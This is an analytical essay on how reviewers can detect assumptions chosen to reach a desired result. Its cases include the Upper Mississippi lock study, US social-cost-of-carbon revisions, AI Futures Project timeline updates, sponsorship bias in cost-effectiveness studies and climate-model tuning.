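To find out which change moved the result, the reviewer swaps the new values into the old model one at a time. The effect of each change depends on the order. Raising the requirement from 8 to 12 and the rate from 1 to 2 moves the date from 2034 to 2032. If she changes the rate first, it takes off four years and the requirement adds two. If she changes the requirement first, it adds four years and the rate takes off six. Neither order is more correct, so she should report both.

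### Where old versions survive

Public code repositories record the date and author of every saved change, often with a note on the reason. They don't record how many times the author ran the model before saving. The Internet Archive keeps dated copies of many web pages, so a reader can sometimes find edits the author didn't mention. Economists often post a working paper years before the journal version, and some journals publish the referees' reports, so a reader can see when a referee asked for a different assumption.

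Governments leave more public records of their revisions than AI companies or private forecasters do. Since 1993, US agencies have had to disclose the substantive changes they make to major rules during White House review. Anyone can request internal records under the Freedom of Information Act, although agencies may withhold documents that show their deliberations, which are usually the ones a reviewer wants most. Lawsuits, whistleblowers and inspectors general reveal further records. The public has no such right to the drafts of AI companies or private forecasters, so the reviewer depends on what they choose to publish. That is a reason not to treat a forecaster who has published many revisions as more suspect than one who has published none.

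A reviewer should also note who paid for or requested each version. A value that changes with the sponsor while the evidence stays the same deserves a closer look.

### The lock study on the Upper Mississippi

The fullest public record of a disputed change comes from the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds and runs locks on American rivers. In the 1990s it spent more than $50 million studying whether to enlarge locks on the Upper Mississippi and Illinois rivers. Most of these locks are 600 feet long, while a modern tow of 15 barges is nearly 1,200 feet long. Crews have to take the tow through in two halves, which adds 45 to 60 minutes. Under federal rules, the Corps could recommend longer locks only if the benefits to the national economy exceeded the costs.

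The economist Donald Sweeney ran the study's economic work from 1993 to 1998. In February 2000 he told the Office of Special Counsel, which handles whistleblower complaints, that senior officers had altered the analysis so that longer locks would pass the test. The U.S. Senate printed his sworn affidavit, which describes the emails, minutes and memos behind each claim.

The dispute centred on a parameter called N, which describes how readily shippers abandon barges when barge transport becomes more expensive. Sweeney's team set it at 2 for grain, using a geometric argument. A river port draws grain from a rough circle of farms around it. When barge rates rise, the farthest farmers sell locally or use the railway instead, so the circle shrinks and traffic falls with its area, which is proportional to the square of the radius. If the radius shrinks by 10%, the port loses 19% of its grain when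 N is 2 but only 12% when N is 1.2. A lower N therefore means more barges queuing in the future, which makes a longer lock worth more.

| Date | Who proposed the value | N for grain | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before mid-1998 | Sweeney's team | 2.0 | The circle argument |
| August 1998 | Outside agricultural economists | Between 1 and 2 | Expert judgement |
| August 1998 | The Corps's economics panel | 1.5 | A compromise |
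| March 1999 | Mark Burton, a transport economist the Corps hired | 2.0 | His own review of the model |
| May 1999 | Colonel James Mudd, the district commander in charge of the economic work | 1.2 | A weighted average from an Iowa grain survey |

With the parameter set at 2.0 or 1.5, the model showed that the costs of longer locks would exceed their benefits for decades. In September 1998 the study's manager, Dudley Hanson, wrote down guidance from Major General Fuhrman, who directed the Corps's civil works. If the demand curves and growth forecasts didn't capture the need for improvements, Hanson wrote, "then we have to figure out some other way to do it". Richard Manguno, the economist who had replaced Sweeney, told his superiors that he couldn't justify going below 1.5.

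Mudd got 1.2 by dividing Iowa into three bands. He gave grain an N of 1 near the river, 1.5 in the middle of the state and 2 in the west, and weighted each value by how much grain the band sent to the river. He then applied the average to all farm products from every origin on both rivers. The survey described grain flows in 1994, and the range of 1 to 2 came from the experts who had met in August 1998, so both were available when the economics panel settled on 1.5. The main new evidence between the 1.5 and 1.2 estimates was Burton's report, which supported a higher N.

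Mudd also knew roughly which value would justify the locks. According to Sweeney, at a meeting on 5 May 1999 a senior planner repeatedly asked Manguno for the break-even N. Manguno wouldn't give it, and Mudd said he had worked out that it was about 1.2. Sweeney wasn't there and relied on colleagues. But PEER, which represented Sweeney, quotes the Army Inspector General's summary of Mudd's testimony in its *Response to the Testimony of James V. Mudd* (2001). Mudd recalled joking that the figure was 1.25, which he had guessed from model results he had seen since the previous autumn. Three weeks after the meeting, Mudd told Manguno to use 1.2.

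Other inputs moved within the same few months, and all of them favoured longer locks:

- In January 1999 Manguno was under instructions to assume that towboats would help one another through in at most 5% of passages. The model had predicted more than half at congested locks.
- In May, two weeks after a private meeting with barge industry representatives, the project manager announced that the allowance for cost overruns had fallen from 35% to 25%. That alone cuts the estimated cost of a lock by about 7%.
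- The same announcement included large savings from avoided repairs to the old locks. Earlier engineering work had found none. By November these savings made up $7.1 million of the $8.7 million a year in net benefits from extending five locks.

The Corps presented the new result in the summer of 1999. For a plan to extend seven locks, the net benefit was about $11 million a year before subtracting a preliminary estimate of $10.5 million for environmental damage. Sweeney concluded that reversing any one of the changes would have eliminated the economic case for the project. Even with all the changes, waiting until 2011 to start building gave a better result in the model than starting earlier. The economics panel objected to the new inputs in June, and the commanding general disbanded it within a week.

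### What the investigators found, and the Corps's defence

The Army's Inspector General upheld Sweeney's main charge. Investigators found that top officials had manipulated data to justify the project, according to Government Executive's *Army IG says Corps of Engineers rigged data on huge project* (2000). They also suspected a preference for large construction throughout the agency, and cited its reliance on outside funding as one cause. Big River Magazine reported their finding that Mudd directed the value of N even though he knew it was mathematically flawed and went against his economists' advice. Three officers received letters of admonishment, but the Inspector General found no blatant fraud, as Carter (2001) noted in *Army Corps of Engineers*, a briefing for Congress.

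Mudd rejected all this in March 2001. The Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' hearing record, *Army Corps of Engineers* (2002), contains his testimony and the documents he relied on. He argued that 1.5 was only the middle of the experts' range, a weak basis for such an important study, and that he had used the only data available. In a signed statement to the Senate, Manguno had conceded that he couldn't rule out 1.2, given the uncertainty. Mudd also said he hadn't known what the result would be, because the model did not yet include environmental costs or the best date to start building.

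The best evidence for Mudd's value of 1.2 came from Robert Hauser, an agricultural economist at the University of Illinois. Hauser understood that the Corps's model implied an elasticity of about 3, so a 1% rise in barge rates would cut grain traffic by about 3%. He and two colleagues had earlier estimated about 2.1 for the Upper Mississippi and about 1 for the Illinois. If they were right, shippers were even less willing to leave the river than Mudd's 1.2 implied. But Hauser wrote this in July 1999, after Mudd had chosen his value.

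Sweeney is right that there is a mathematical error, but it is small. N is an exponent, and averaging exponents isn't the same as averaging the curves they produce. Suppose the three bands have weights of 70%, 20% and 10%, which also give an average N of 1.2. If the port's radius halves, averaging the three curves leaves 44.6% of the traffic, while a single curve with N at 1.2 leaves 43.5%. The shortcut slightly understates future traffic, so it weakened the case for the locks. Applying one state's survey to every port on two rivers is a much more serious weakness.

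Lieutenant General Robert Flowers, who took over the Corps in October 2000, told the Senate that its leaders had stepped in because the economic model wasn't working, and that the study still faced several reviews. Government Executive's *Army Corps chief defends employees accused of data-rigging* (2001) reported that he accepted the Inspector General's finding but defended the integrity of the people involved. To respond to the claim that the Corps was fixing a bad model, PEER cites a memo that Mudd sent two weeks before he chose 1.2. In it, Mudd mentioned a proposal for two or three more months of model building and added, "I've killed that idea."

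The National Research Council's *Inland Navigation System Planning* (2001) reviewed a July 2000 draft of the study. Its committee approved of the theory behind the model but concluded that the Corps shouldn't use the results. It found little empirical basis for any value of N. It called the circle argument elegant but unrealistic, since neighbouring ports' circles overlap, which implies a lower N, and loading costs the same however far the grain has travelled. The committee also pointed out that the Corps had never checked N against what shippers actually did.

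The committee asked whether the evidence supported N, while the Inspector General asked how the officers had chosen it. The record on the second question is unusually clear. Mudd changed the value after seeing the output, without new evidence for the change, and alongside other changes that helped the same conclusion. This doesn't show that 2.0 was right or that Mudd was lying. Sweeney later said that he would use a different equation if he could start again, and the Army's vice chief of staff stopped short of a formal reprimand because he believed that Mudd thought his method was the more reasonable one. In 2007 Congress authorised seven longer locks on the two rivers.

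### The social cost of carbon

The US government has changed its social cost of carbon with almost every change of president. This figure estimates, in dollars, the harm from emitting one more metric ton of carbon dioxide, and agencies use it to value the benefits of rules that cut emissions. An interagency group set it in 2010 by averaging estimates from three climate-economy models, DICE, FUND and PAGE.

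| Period | Value for a ton emitted in 2020 | Whose damage counts | Discount rate | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, by 2016 | $42 in 2007 dollars, or about $50 in 2018 dollars | The world's | 3% | DICE, FUND, PAGE |
| Trump, 2017–2021 | $1 to $7 | The United States' | 7% to 3% | The same |
| Biden, 2021 | $51 | The world's | 3% | The same |
| Environmental Protection Agency, 2023 | $190 | The world's | 2% | New |
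| Trump, since 2025 | None for most purposes | | | |

The causes of the 2017 drop are easy to separate because so little else changed. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the values in 2020, with both in the same year's dollars. At a 3% discount rate, the old figure was $50 and the new one was $7. Counting only damage inside the United States accounts for that entire drop. Raising the rate to 7% lowers the new figure from $7 to $1. The calculation used the same models as before, so it included no new climate science.

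The administration justified the change by citing President Trump's order that agencies follow a 2003 White House circular, which recommends discount rates of 3% and 7% and asks agencies to focus on effects on Americans. Some economists, including Ted Gayer and Kip Viscusi, defend the domestic focus because Americans pay for the rules. Others reply that a country that ignores the harm it does abroad can't expect other countries to cut emissions on its behalf, and that the models were never built to isolate American damage. A reviewer can fairly ask why the answer changed in 2017, but she can't use climate data to settle a dispute about what to count.

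In 2021 the Biden administration restored the earlier $42 and adjusted it for inflation, which gave $51. None of the sevenfold increase from $7 to $51 came from scientists finding that climate change was worse than they had thought.

New science accounts for part of the move to $190. The Environmental Protection Agency combined three new estimates of climate damage, one of them from a model that Kevin Rennert and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2022. That model gave $80 at the old 3% discount rate and $185 at 2%. Better climate modelling and newer research on damage such as heat deaths and crop losses therefore raised the figure by a little over half, from $51 to $80, and lowering the rate to 2% more than doubled it. On a logarithmic scale, about a third of the increase from $51 to $185 came from the science and two thirds from the discount rate.

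The lower discount rate was also based on evidence. The 3% in the 2003 circular came from the average inflation-adjusted return on US government bonds over the previous 30 years. By 2023 that return had fallen substantially, and repeating the calculation with public bond data gave about 2%. Economists still disagree about whether bond returns are the right guide for damage centuries away, the question that divided Stern and Nordhaus, but the agency applied its existing method to new data. Nobody had offered comparable new evidence for moving to 7% in 2017.

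Each of these changes suited the policies of the administration that made it, so each is worth checking. The fall to between $1 and $7 came entirely from choices about what to count and how to discount it, and the 2021 recovery came from reversing those choices. But the 2023 increase would have been substantial even with the old discount rate.

In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the interagency group again and criticised its calculation as politicised and weakly grounded in evidence. That May, the White House budget office told agencies to stop putting a dollar value on greenhouse gas emissions except where the law plainly requires it. Leaving a cost out of a benefit-cost analysis has the same effect as setting it to zero. Wide uncertainty is a poor reason to do that, because zero is well outside the range of $44 to $413 that Rennert and colleagues gave.

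### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times since it published *AI 2027* in April 2025, and has explained each revision in public. Its first model gave median dates of 2027 to 2028 for the superhuman coder (SC). In December 2025 the project replaced that model with one whose median was 2032. The forecasters attributed most of the delay to a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding, and wrote that better modelling had changed their forecast more than new data had.

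titotal's backcast had also found an error in that part of the old model, so there was outside evidence of a problem. The new date was unwelcome to Kokotajlo, a co-author, who wrote that the model clashed with his sense that full coding automation was less than five years away, but that he was mostly going with the model anyway. A forecaster who was back-solving would have adjusted the inputs until the clash went away.

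Lifland handled his doubts about the model by publishing two dates. With his inputs, the new model gave late 2030 for the Automated Coder (AC), while his overall judgement was mid-2032. He added the extra year and a half mainly for things the model might have missed. He had done the same with the *AI 2027* model, which gave December 2028 for SC when he personally said 2030, and he thought later events had favoured his own date. Publishing both dates lets readers see how much of the forecast comes from the model and how much from Lifland. If a forecaster instead quietly raises an input to reach 2032, readers see the same date but mistake his judgement for the model's result. However, nothing in the model limits the size of a separate adjustment, so readers have to judge Lifland's reasons.

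In April 2026 the forecasts moved the other way. The AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median for AC had gone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. But the December post had given Lifland's median as mid-2032, so a reviewer who took both dates from the April post would slightly understate his change. It is safer to take each earlier forecast from the document that reported it at the time.

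Several of the reasons rest on public data. METR had released a new version of its time-horizon measurements, with a faster trend, and had tested newer models, including Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thinks AC requires from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, a change nobody can check against a measurement.

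A rough calculation shows how much each change matters. Suppose AI can do one-hour tasks at 80% success, a working year has 2,000 hours, and every doubling takes the same time. Reaching three-year tasks takes about 69 months at the old doubling time, and reaching one-year tasks takes about 44 at the new one. The faster doubling accounts for 16 to 19 months of the 25-month difference, depending on the order of the changes. The full model speeds up over time, so the real effects were smaller, but most of Kokotajlo's move probably came from the faster doubling, the input that outsiders can check. The project also cited Anthropic's rapid revenue growth and the continued confidence of researchers inside AI companies, some of whom had spoken only in private.

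The August update changed the method but hardly moved the dates. The forecasters gave most weight to coding uplift, because nobody knows what time horizon would correspond to AC. An unchanged result after a major change of method can be a sign that someone adjusted the inputs to keep it, but the project's website still lets visitors switch back to time horizons and compare. The forecasters also clarified that their dates assume nobody deliberately slows AI down, which only some of them had been assuming. They edited their older supporting documents to match, so someone comparing a 2025 forecast with a later one should look for an archived copy.

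| Update | Forecast | Main reason for the change | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | SC in 2027–2028 (model), 2030 (Lifland) | First published model | Code and METR's data, though not the choice of growth curve |
| December 2025 | AC in late 2029 (Kokotajlo), mid-2032 (Lifland) | Less help from AI before full automation | The model itself, though many inputs are guesses |
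| April 2026 | AC in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) | Faster time-horizon trend | METR's measurements, but not the lower requirement |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo little changed, Lifland January 2030 | Switch to coding uplift as the main measure | The old method, still on the website, and some of the uplift sources |
| November 2026 | AI that can replace human researchers in 2027 | METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic | Only part of the evidence |

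Lifland's last move was the largest towards an earlier date. In August he expected AC in January 2030, and three months later he expected a harder milestone in 2027, at least two years sooner. The main evidence behind that move is METR's partly redacted assessment of Anthropic, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement for it.

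## Looking for patterns across many estimates

A suspicious number in a single model usually has a possible innocent explanation that a reviewer can seldom rule out. When hundreds of analysts have estimated the same sort of quantity, the reviewer can also look for patterns across their estimates. The results should scatter fairly smoothly if all the analysts chose their inputs without regard to the result. If many of them aimed for the same convenient value, the results will cluster there, or the inputs will be related in ways that independent choices wouldn't produce. From such a pattern, the reviewer can tell that something besides evidence shaped some of the field's numbers, but not which ones.

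### Results on the convenient side of a threshold

Health economists have one of the largest collections of comparable results. A cost-effectiveness analysis divides a treatment's extra cost by the extra health it provides, measured in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health. Insurers and governments use the ratio to decide what to pay for, and American analysts have often treated $50,000 per QALY as the limit of good value.

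Suppose a new drug costs $30,000 more than the old one and patients gain 0.5 QALYs during the trial, a ratio of $60,000 per QALY. The analyst must also estimate how long the benefit lasts after the trial ends, which nobody has measured. If she assumes it lasts long enough to add another 0.15 QALYs, the ratio falls to about $46,000 and the drug passes.

*Bias in published cost effectiveness studies* (Bell, Urbach and colleagues, 2006) covers 494 cost-effectiveness analyses published by 2001. *Industry sponsorship bias in cost effectiveness analysis* (Xie and Zhou, 2022) covers 8,192 analyses from a later edition of the same registry, so the two samples overlap. The odds ratios below compare industry-sponsored analyses with others, after adjusting for differences such as the disease.

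| | Bell and colleagues | Xie and Zhou |
|---|---|---|
| Analyses | 494, with 1,433 ratios | 8,192, with one main ratio each |
| Share with industry sponsors | about 18% | 30% |
| Odds ratio for a result below $20,000 | 2.1 | |
| Below $50,000 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Below $100,000 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Below $150,000 | | 3.3 |

In the larger sample, 78% of industry-sponsored ratios were below $50,000, against 65% of the rest. Those are odds of about 3.6 to 1 and 1.9 to 1, so the odds ratio is 1.9, or 2.1 after the adjustments. An odds ratio of 2 therefore doesn't mean twice as many favourable results. Where a treatment was both better and more expensive than the alternative, industry-sponsored ratios were 33% lower, so a drug that other analysts would put at $70,000 per QALY would come out at $47,000.

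Bell and colleagues also found that few ratios fell between $50,000 and $100,000, while many were below $20,000 and some were above $100,000. They suggested that, if bias explains this, analysts were aiming for somewhere between $20,000 and $50,000. However, their counts show a steady decline rather than a gap. Excluding treatments that save money, there are about 290 ratios per $10,000 up to $20,000, about 87 per $10,000 from there to $50,000, and about 31 per $10,000 from there to $100,000. This decline would also appear if most treatments were cheap for their benefits and a few were very expensive. To detect steering towards a threshold, a reviewer should count results in narrow bands on either side of it, such as $45,000–50,000 and $50,000–55,000. Unbiased results should fill the two bands about equally, so 40 results in the lower band and 12 in the upper one would be hard to explain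 any other way. The sponsorship figures are strong evidence of a general bias, but much weaker evidence of clustering at $50,000.

The tilt could have arisen without anyone back-solving an assumption. Companies may drop products that look like poor value, or pay for analyses only of their best ones. They may also pay for many analyses and publish only the flattering ones. Bell and colleagues list both possibilities alongside deliberate modelling for a favourable ratio, and their data can't distinguish between the three explanations. Xie and Zhou add that the registry doesn't record whether the analyst compared the treatment with a sensible alternative.

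Comparing analyses of the same product avoids some of this problem. British manufacturers submit analyses to the agency that advises the National Health Service, and academics then assess the same treatments. Bell and colleagues cite a study of these pairs, in which the manufacturers' ratios were significantly lower than the academics'. Manufacturers' choice of good products can't explain that difference. Xie and Zhou found a clear sponsorship gap in analyses that relied on a model but not in those that used patient records from a trial, where analysts have far fewer inputs to choose. Trial-based analyses were a minority, so a gap among them would be harder to detect, but a reviewer would expect this contrast if sponsors' analysts were picking convenient inputs.

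Quality scores didn't reveal the problem. The registry rates each analysis from 0 to 7 for methods and reporting, and industry-sponsored analyses were more likely than others to score above 5. Industry sponsorship doesn't fully explain the pattern, since about two thirds of the ratios from analysts without industry sponsors were also below $50,000.

### Inputs that offset each other

Sometimes the results agree suspiciously well while the inputs behind them disagree. Climate modellers found this in their own work. A model's climate sensitivity is how much the Earth eventually warms if carbon dioxide doubles. Its forcing is the push that people have given to the Earth's energy balance so far, in watts per square metre. Greenhouse gases push it upwards, and aerosols, fine particles that come mostly from burning fuel, push it down by an uncertain amount. A rough formula connects them:

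warming so far = sensitivity × (forcing − heat entering the ocean) ÷ 3.7

The 3.7 is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. A modeller can use 0.7°C of past warming and 0.7 watts of heat entering the ocean to solve for the forcing that each sensitivity requires. The last column adds 3 watts of greenhouse forcing, with ocean heat uptake unchanged.

| Sensitivity | Forcing needed to match past warming | Further warming from 3 more watts |
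|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 2.0 | 1.6°C |
| 3°C | 1.6 | 2.4°C |
| 4.5°C | 1.3 | 3.6°C |

All three rows reproduce the past equally well, but they disagree by more than a factor of two about the future.

Kiehl (2007), in *Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity*, found this trade-off in a wide range of real models. The models produced similar twentieth-century warming, but their total forcing differed by a factor of two, and those with higher sensitivity had lower forcing. Much of the spread in forcing came from aerosols, whose assumed cooling varied threefold.

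A year later, Knutti (2008) checked the next generation of climate models in *Why are climate models reproducing the observed global surface warming so well?* He found a correlation of about −0.5 between sensitivity and forcing, which he thought was unlikely to be due to chance. He considered it plausible that modelling teams had chosen data sets, and decided which uncertain processes to include, partly by whether the model matched the observed warming. For example, only 7 of the 23 models included the way aerosols brighten clouds. Adding a large cooling effect of this kind would have made many of the models warm too little.

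### Tuning in the open

Thorsten Mauritsen and Erich Roeckner deliberately and openly did what Knutti suspected others of doing without a record. Their team at the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology had corrected some programming errors in the institute's climate model, and the corrected version had a sensitivity of about 7°C, twice the earlier figure. Even the old version had warmed more than the Earth had. *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model* (Mauritsen and Roeckner, 2020) describes how they set a target sensitivity of about 3°C and adjusted the model's clouds to reach it.

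Their most effective change was to make shallow tropical clouds mix faster with the surrounding air, which kept them from thinning out so quickly as the model warmed. Further work pushed the sensitivity back up to nearly 5°C, and they found the settings responsible. The final model had a sensitivity of 2.8°C and matched the observed warming very well. They say they would probably have rejected a version with a sensitivity below 2°C, because it would have warmed too little.

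That good match doesn't confirm the model. If the Earth's true sensitivity were 4.5°C and aerosols had hidden much of the warming, the team would still have adjusted the clouds until the model matched the measured warming. The match was about equally likely whether the final sensitivity was right or wrong, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. The 2.8°C isn't a fresh estimate of the Earth's sensitivity either, because the target reflected what the team believed in 2014, when 3°C had been the standard best estimate for decades. Averaging their model with others would count that old estimate again.

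Mauritsen and Roeckner accept that matching past warming is a necessary but insufficient test of a climate model. They defend tuning to the record by arguing that the line between tuning a model and developing it is blurred anyway, since a team that leaves out an uncertain process because its model already matches the record has also used the record. In a survey they cite of 23 modelling centres, 35% called twentieth-century warming an important target during development, and 30% said they didn't consider it at all. They want every centre to document how far the record influenced its choices.

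In his reply, Knutti says there is nothing wrong with the correlation, because past warming is good evidence about which combinations of sensitivity and forcing are possible. He thinks modellers should use the warming record to constrain their inputs and stop presenting the match between simulated and observed warming as an independent test. He adds that scientists attribute warming to people mainly through its pattern in space and time, so the attribution never depended on that match. He also calculated that removing the correlation would hardly change the range of projections for 2100, when greenhouse gases far outweigh aerosols.

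This seems right, and it means that a reviewer who finds offsetting inputs has found calibration, which becomes back-solving only when somebody presents the agreement as support. She should then look for data that the modellers didn't use, such as the timing of the warming. Mauritsen and Roeckner used a much simpler model to calculate what would have happened if they had kept the 7°C sensitivity and offset it with strong aerosol cooling. Total warming came out about right, but the 1960s to the early 2000s were too cold, because aerosol cooling grew until the 1970s and then levelled off while greenhouse gases kept rising.

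Morgenstern (2024), in *Using historical temperature to constrain the climate sensitivity*, found that in the next generation of models, those with high sensitivity still tended to have strong aerosol cooling. He then used the full history of temperatures to estimate the amount of cooling that fits best, which was about half of what the models simulate, give or take 39 percentage points.

### Predictions that follow the predictor

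The best-known collection of AI predictions comes from *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). It uses a database of 257 statements about AI going back to 1950, 95 of which gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular suspicions about where such dates come from.

One proposed pattern is the Maes-Garreau law, which the *Wired* editor Kevin Kelly named in 2007. According to this law, people predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Of these, 12 (22%) put AI within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the predicted dates had been spread evenly from thirty years before expected death to thirty years after, about 17% would have fallen in that window, so there is little sign of the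 law.

The other suspicion is that forecasters always put AI about twenty years away. A forecaster who does so can claim that her work matters soon, yet will probably have retired before anyone can prove her wrong. Armstrong and Sotala found what they called weak evidence of this pattern. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 others. Part of the clustering may come from how Armstrong turned statements into dates. He took the midpoint of any range, so he recorded "in 10 to 30 years" as 20.

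Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts and non-experts predict alike, but AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traced that finding to a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded how someone had reached a prediction, not whether that person was an expert. Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with the correction, which was possible only because they had published their data. When Armstrong regrouped the predictions, 54% of those from researchers working on general AI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% from other AI researchers and 47% from futurists.

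Later surveys put the same question to many people at once, so we can see whether the expected date recedes as time passes. In 2016, researchers who publish at the main AI conferences gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by about 2061. Another group gave about 2060 in 2022, and the date moved to 2047 in 2023. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 38 and then to 24, whereas it would have stayed constant if AI were always "twenty years away". But the answers depended heavily on wording. When the 2023 survey asked about automating every occupation, the median answer was 2116.

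By 2025 some groups expected AI much sooner. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, participants in its 2025 forecasting survey gave a median of 2030 for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task. They chose to answer a survey about AI progress, so they probably differ from researchers in general. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a panel of experts expected large effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about the speed. The institute later revised its report because, for one question, it had treated panellists' predictions of the panel's future opinion as ordinary probabilities.

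Forecasters' past accuracy can't yet show whose AI timelines are right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared survey participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later, and found that the two groups predicted 2025's developments about equally well.

A reviewer can apply the same test to one forecaster who has published several dates. Lifland put the Automated Coder about six and a half years away in December 2025, about four years away in April 2026 and a little over three years away in August. The time remaining in his forecasts shrank much faster than time passed, which is the opposite of the pattern Armstrong and Sotala were looking for.

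### Errors that all favour one side

When a model contains several mistakes, their directions are informative too. An honest slip in a timeline model should be about as likely to make the date too early as too late. If so, the chance that n independent errors all go the same way is

2^(1−n)

If errors are equally likely to go in either direction, each one after the first has a 50% chance of matching it. The chance that all the errors go the same way by coincidence is therefore 25% for three errors, about 6% for five, and under 1% for eight. The chance that at least seven of eight agree is 7%. These chances halve if the reviewer named the suspected direction before looking, because the first error then has to match her prediction too.

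The test works on a single model, and on changes as well as errors. Four changes to the Upper Mississippi lock study within a few months all favoured longer locks. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all four would go the same way one time in eight. That is suggestive, but the memos and testimony were far better evidence.

The formula works only if its assumptions hold, and critics tend to violate them without noticing. It assumes that errors are independent, so one wrong growth rate used in three places counts as one error. It also assumes that each error is equally likely to go in either direction, but many are not. Because of the planning fallacy, for example, omissions usually make a timeline too early, even if its author has no preference about the date. Finally, it assumes that the reviewer searched equally hard for errors in both directions, which a sceptic looking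 for reasons why a forecast is too early has not done.

In *AI 2027*, titotal found many faults, but few have a direction that a reviewer could count. The 3-month doubling time made the forecast earlier, but the mistakes in the graph changed no dates, and the hand-set RE-Bench dates differed from the fitted curve in opposite directions for the two forecasters. A sign test on these faults could not show that the assumptions were back-solved.

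Even a lopsided count that passes all these checks doesn't show intent, because a modeller who rechecks only unwelcome results can produce one honestly.

### Too few forecasts, and too alike

Most of these tests need far more independent estimates than AI timeline models provide. Bell and colleagues had 1,433 ratios, whereas at most a few dozen detailed models of AI timelines exist. Six of them would have to fall close to a threshold, all on the same side, before the probability of this happening by chance dropped to 3%. The right threshold is also unclear, because nobody approves or rejects AI forecasts based on a fixed date. A reviewer who picks 2030 after seeing that forecasts cluster before that year is choosing the test to fit the data.

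Offsetting inputs are no easier to detect. With five forecasts, the correlation between two inputs must exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, or 0.44 with twenty. The forecasts also need to share inputs, but the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters don't correspond neatly to the eight in Kwa's model.

The dependence between forecasts reduces their number further. If n estimates have errors that correlate with one another at r, their average is worth only as much as

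n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. Ten forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8, and even a thousand would be worth no more than 2. A correlation that high is plausible here. Many timeline forecasts extrapolate METR's time horizons, the forecasters read and advise one another, and Greenblatt's opinion affects two of the three inputs in Kokotajlo's formula. Knutti described climate models as an "ensemble of opportunity" that shares biases, and AI forecasts fit the phrase better still.

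Selective publication can also create every one of these patterns without anyone adjusting an input. Suppose nine forecasters use the toy model with every combination of 4, 8 or 12 orders of magnitude still needed and 0.5, 1 or 1.5 gained a year. Across all nine, the two inputs are uncorrelated. If only forecasts of 5 to 12 years seem credible enough to publish, only five are published, and the correlation between their inputs is 0.64. Forecasters who think more progress is needed now appear to assume a faster rate to compensate, although each of them chose both numbers honestly.

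Published forecasts are probably biased towards early dates. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* argues that people are more likely to state a belief when they think others don't share it, so someone who expects AI soon has more reason to write about it than someone who expects little to happen. It estimates that this shifts median dates by less than a decade. That was modest when typical forecasts were 40 years out, but many forecasts in 2026 are less than a decade out. Surveys avoid some of this bias by collecting every respondent's answer, and AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions* notes that their dates tend to be somewhat later than those in public statements. But surveys of AI researchers still have a selection bias, because people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to become AI researchers and so to be surveyed.

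## Deriving the value again independently

When there are too few forecasts to show a pattern, a reviewer can re-derive a value or result, or ask someone else to do it. Re-derivation means estimating it again without relying on the original authors' choices. In practice, the second estimator nearly always keeps something from the original, such as its code, formula or sources, and re-derivation can't test whatever she kept.

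### Four ways to do it again

| What the reviewer does | Rough cost | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reruns the authors' code | Hours | Published results that the code doesn't produce | Every bug and assumption in the code |
| Rebuilds the model from its written description | Days or weeks | Bugs, and choices that the description leaves out | Bad inputs and a bad functional form |
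| Has other people estimate the inputs without seeing the originals | Weeks, plus the experts' time | Inputs far from what informed people would choose | Mistakes in the model's structure, and errors that all the experts share |
| Reaches the same quantity by another method | Months, if another method exists | A structure that fixes the answer | Errors common to both methods |

Suppose the modeller in the toy forecast wanted 2030, so she set the gain to 2 orders of magnitude a year. Rerunning her spreadsheet gives 2030, and so does a new spreadsheet built from her description, because 8 divided by 2 is 4 in both. The reviewer can see that 2 is unusual only by asking other people to estimate the rate. If three people say 0.8, 1 and 1.3, the published 2 is higher than all of their estimates.

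That is weaker evidence than it looks. If the modeller's value came from the same spread of honest opinion as the other three, it had a 25% chance of being the highest of the four. The reviewer would need 19 outside estimates, all below 2, to bring that chance down to 5%. The size of the gap matters too, and a published rate of 10 would look strange next to those three answers. But judging the gap requires some idea of how widely honest estimates vary, and three answers give little information about that. It makes sense to spend the experts' time on the decisive inputs.

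### What outside readers changed in *AI 2027*

The *AI 2027* forecasters published their code, and the AI Futures Project offered money to people who found faults in it. It paid $500 each to two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson. Addressing all their criticisms, along with a few smaller fixes of the project's own, moved Lifland's median date for the superhuman coder (SC) in the time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of SC by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

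Rerunning the published code would only have reproduced the old date, and changing one setting didn't help much. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response to titotal, describes an earlier run of the simulation with the chance of superexponential growth set to almost zero because it looked suspicious. That check still missed the curve's strange behavior and several other problems that titotal found by working through the model's parts.

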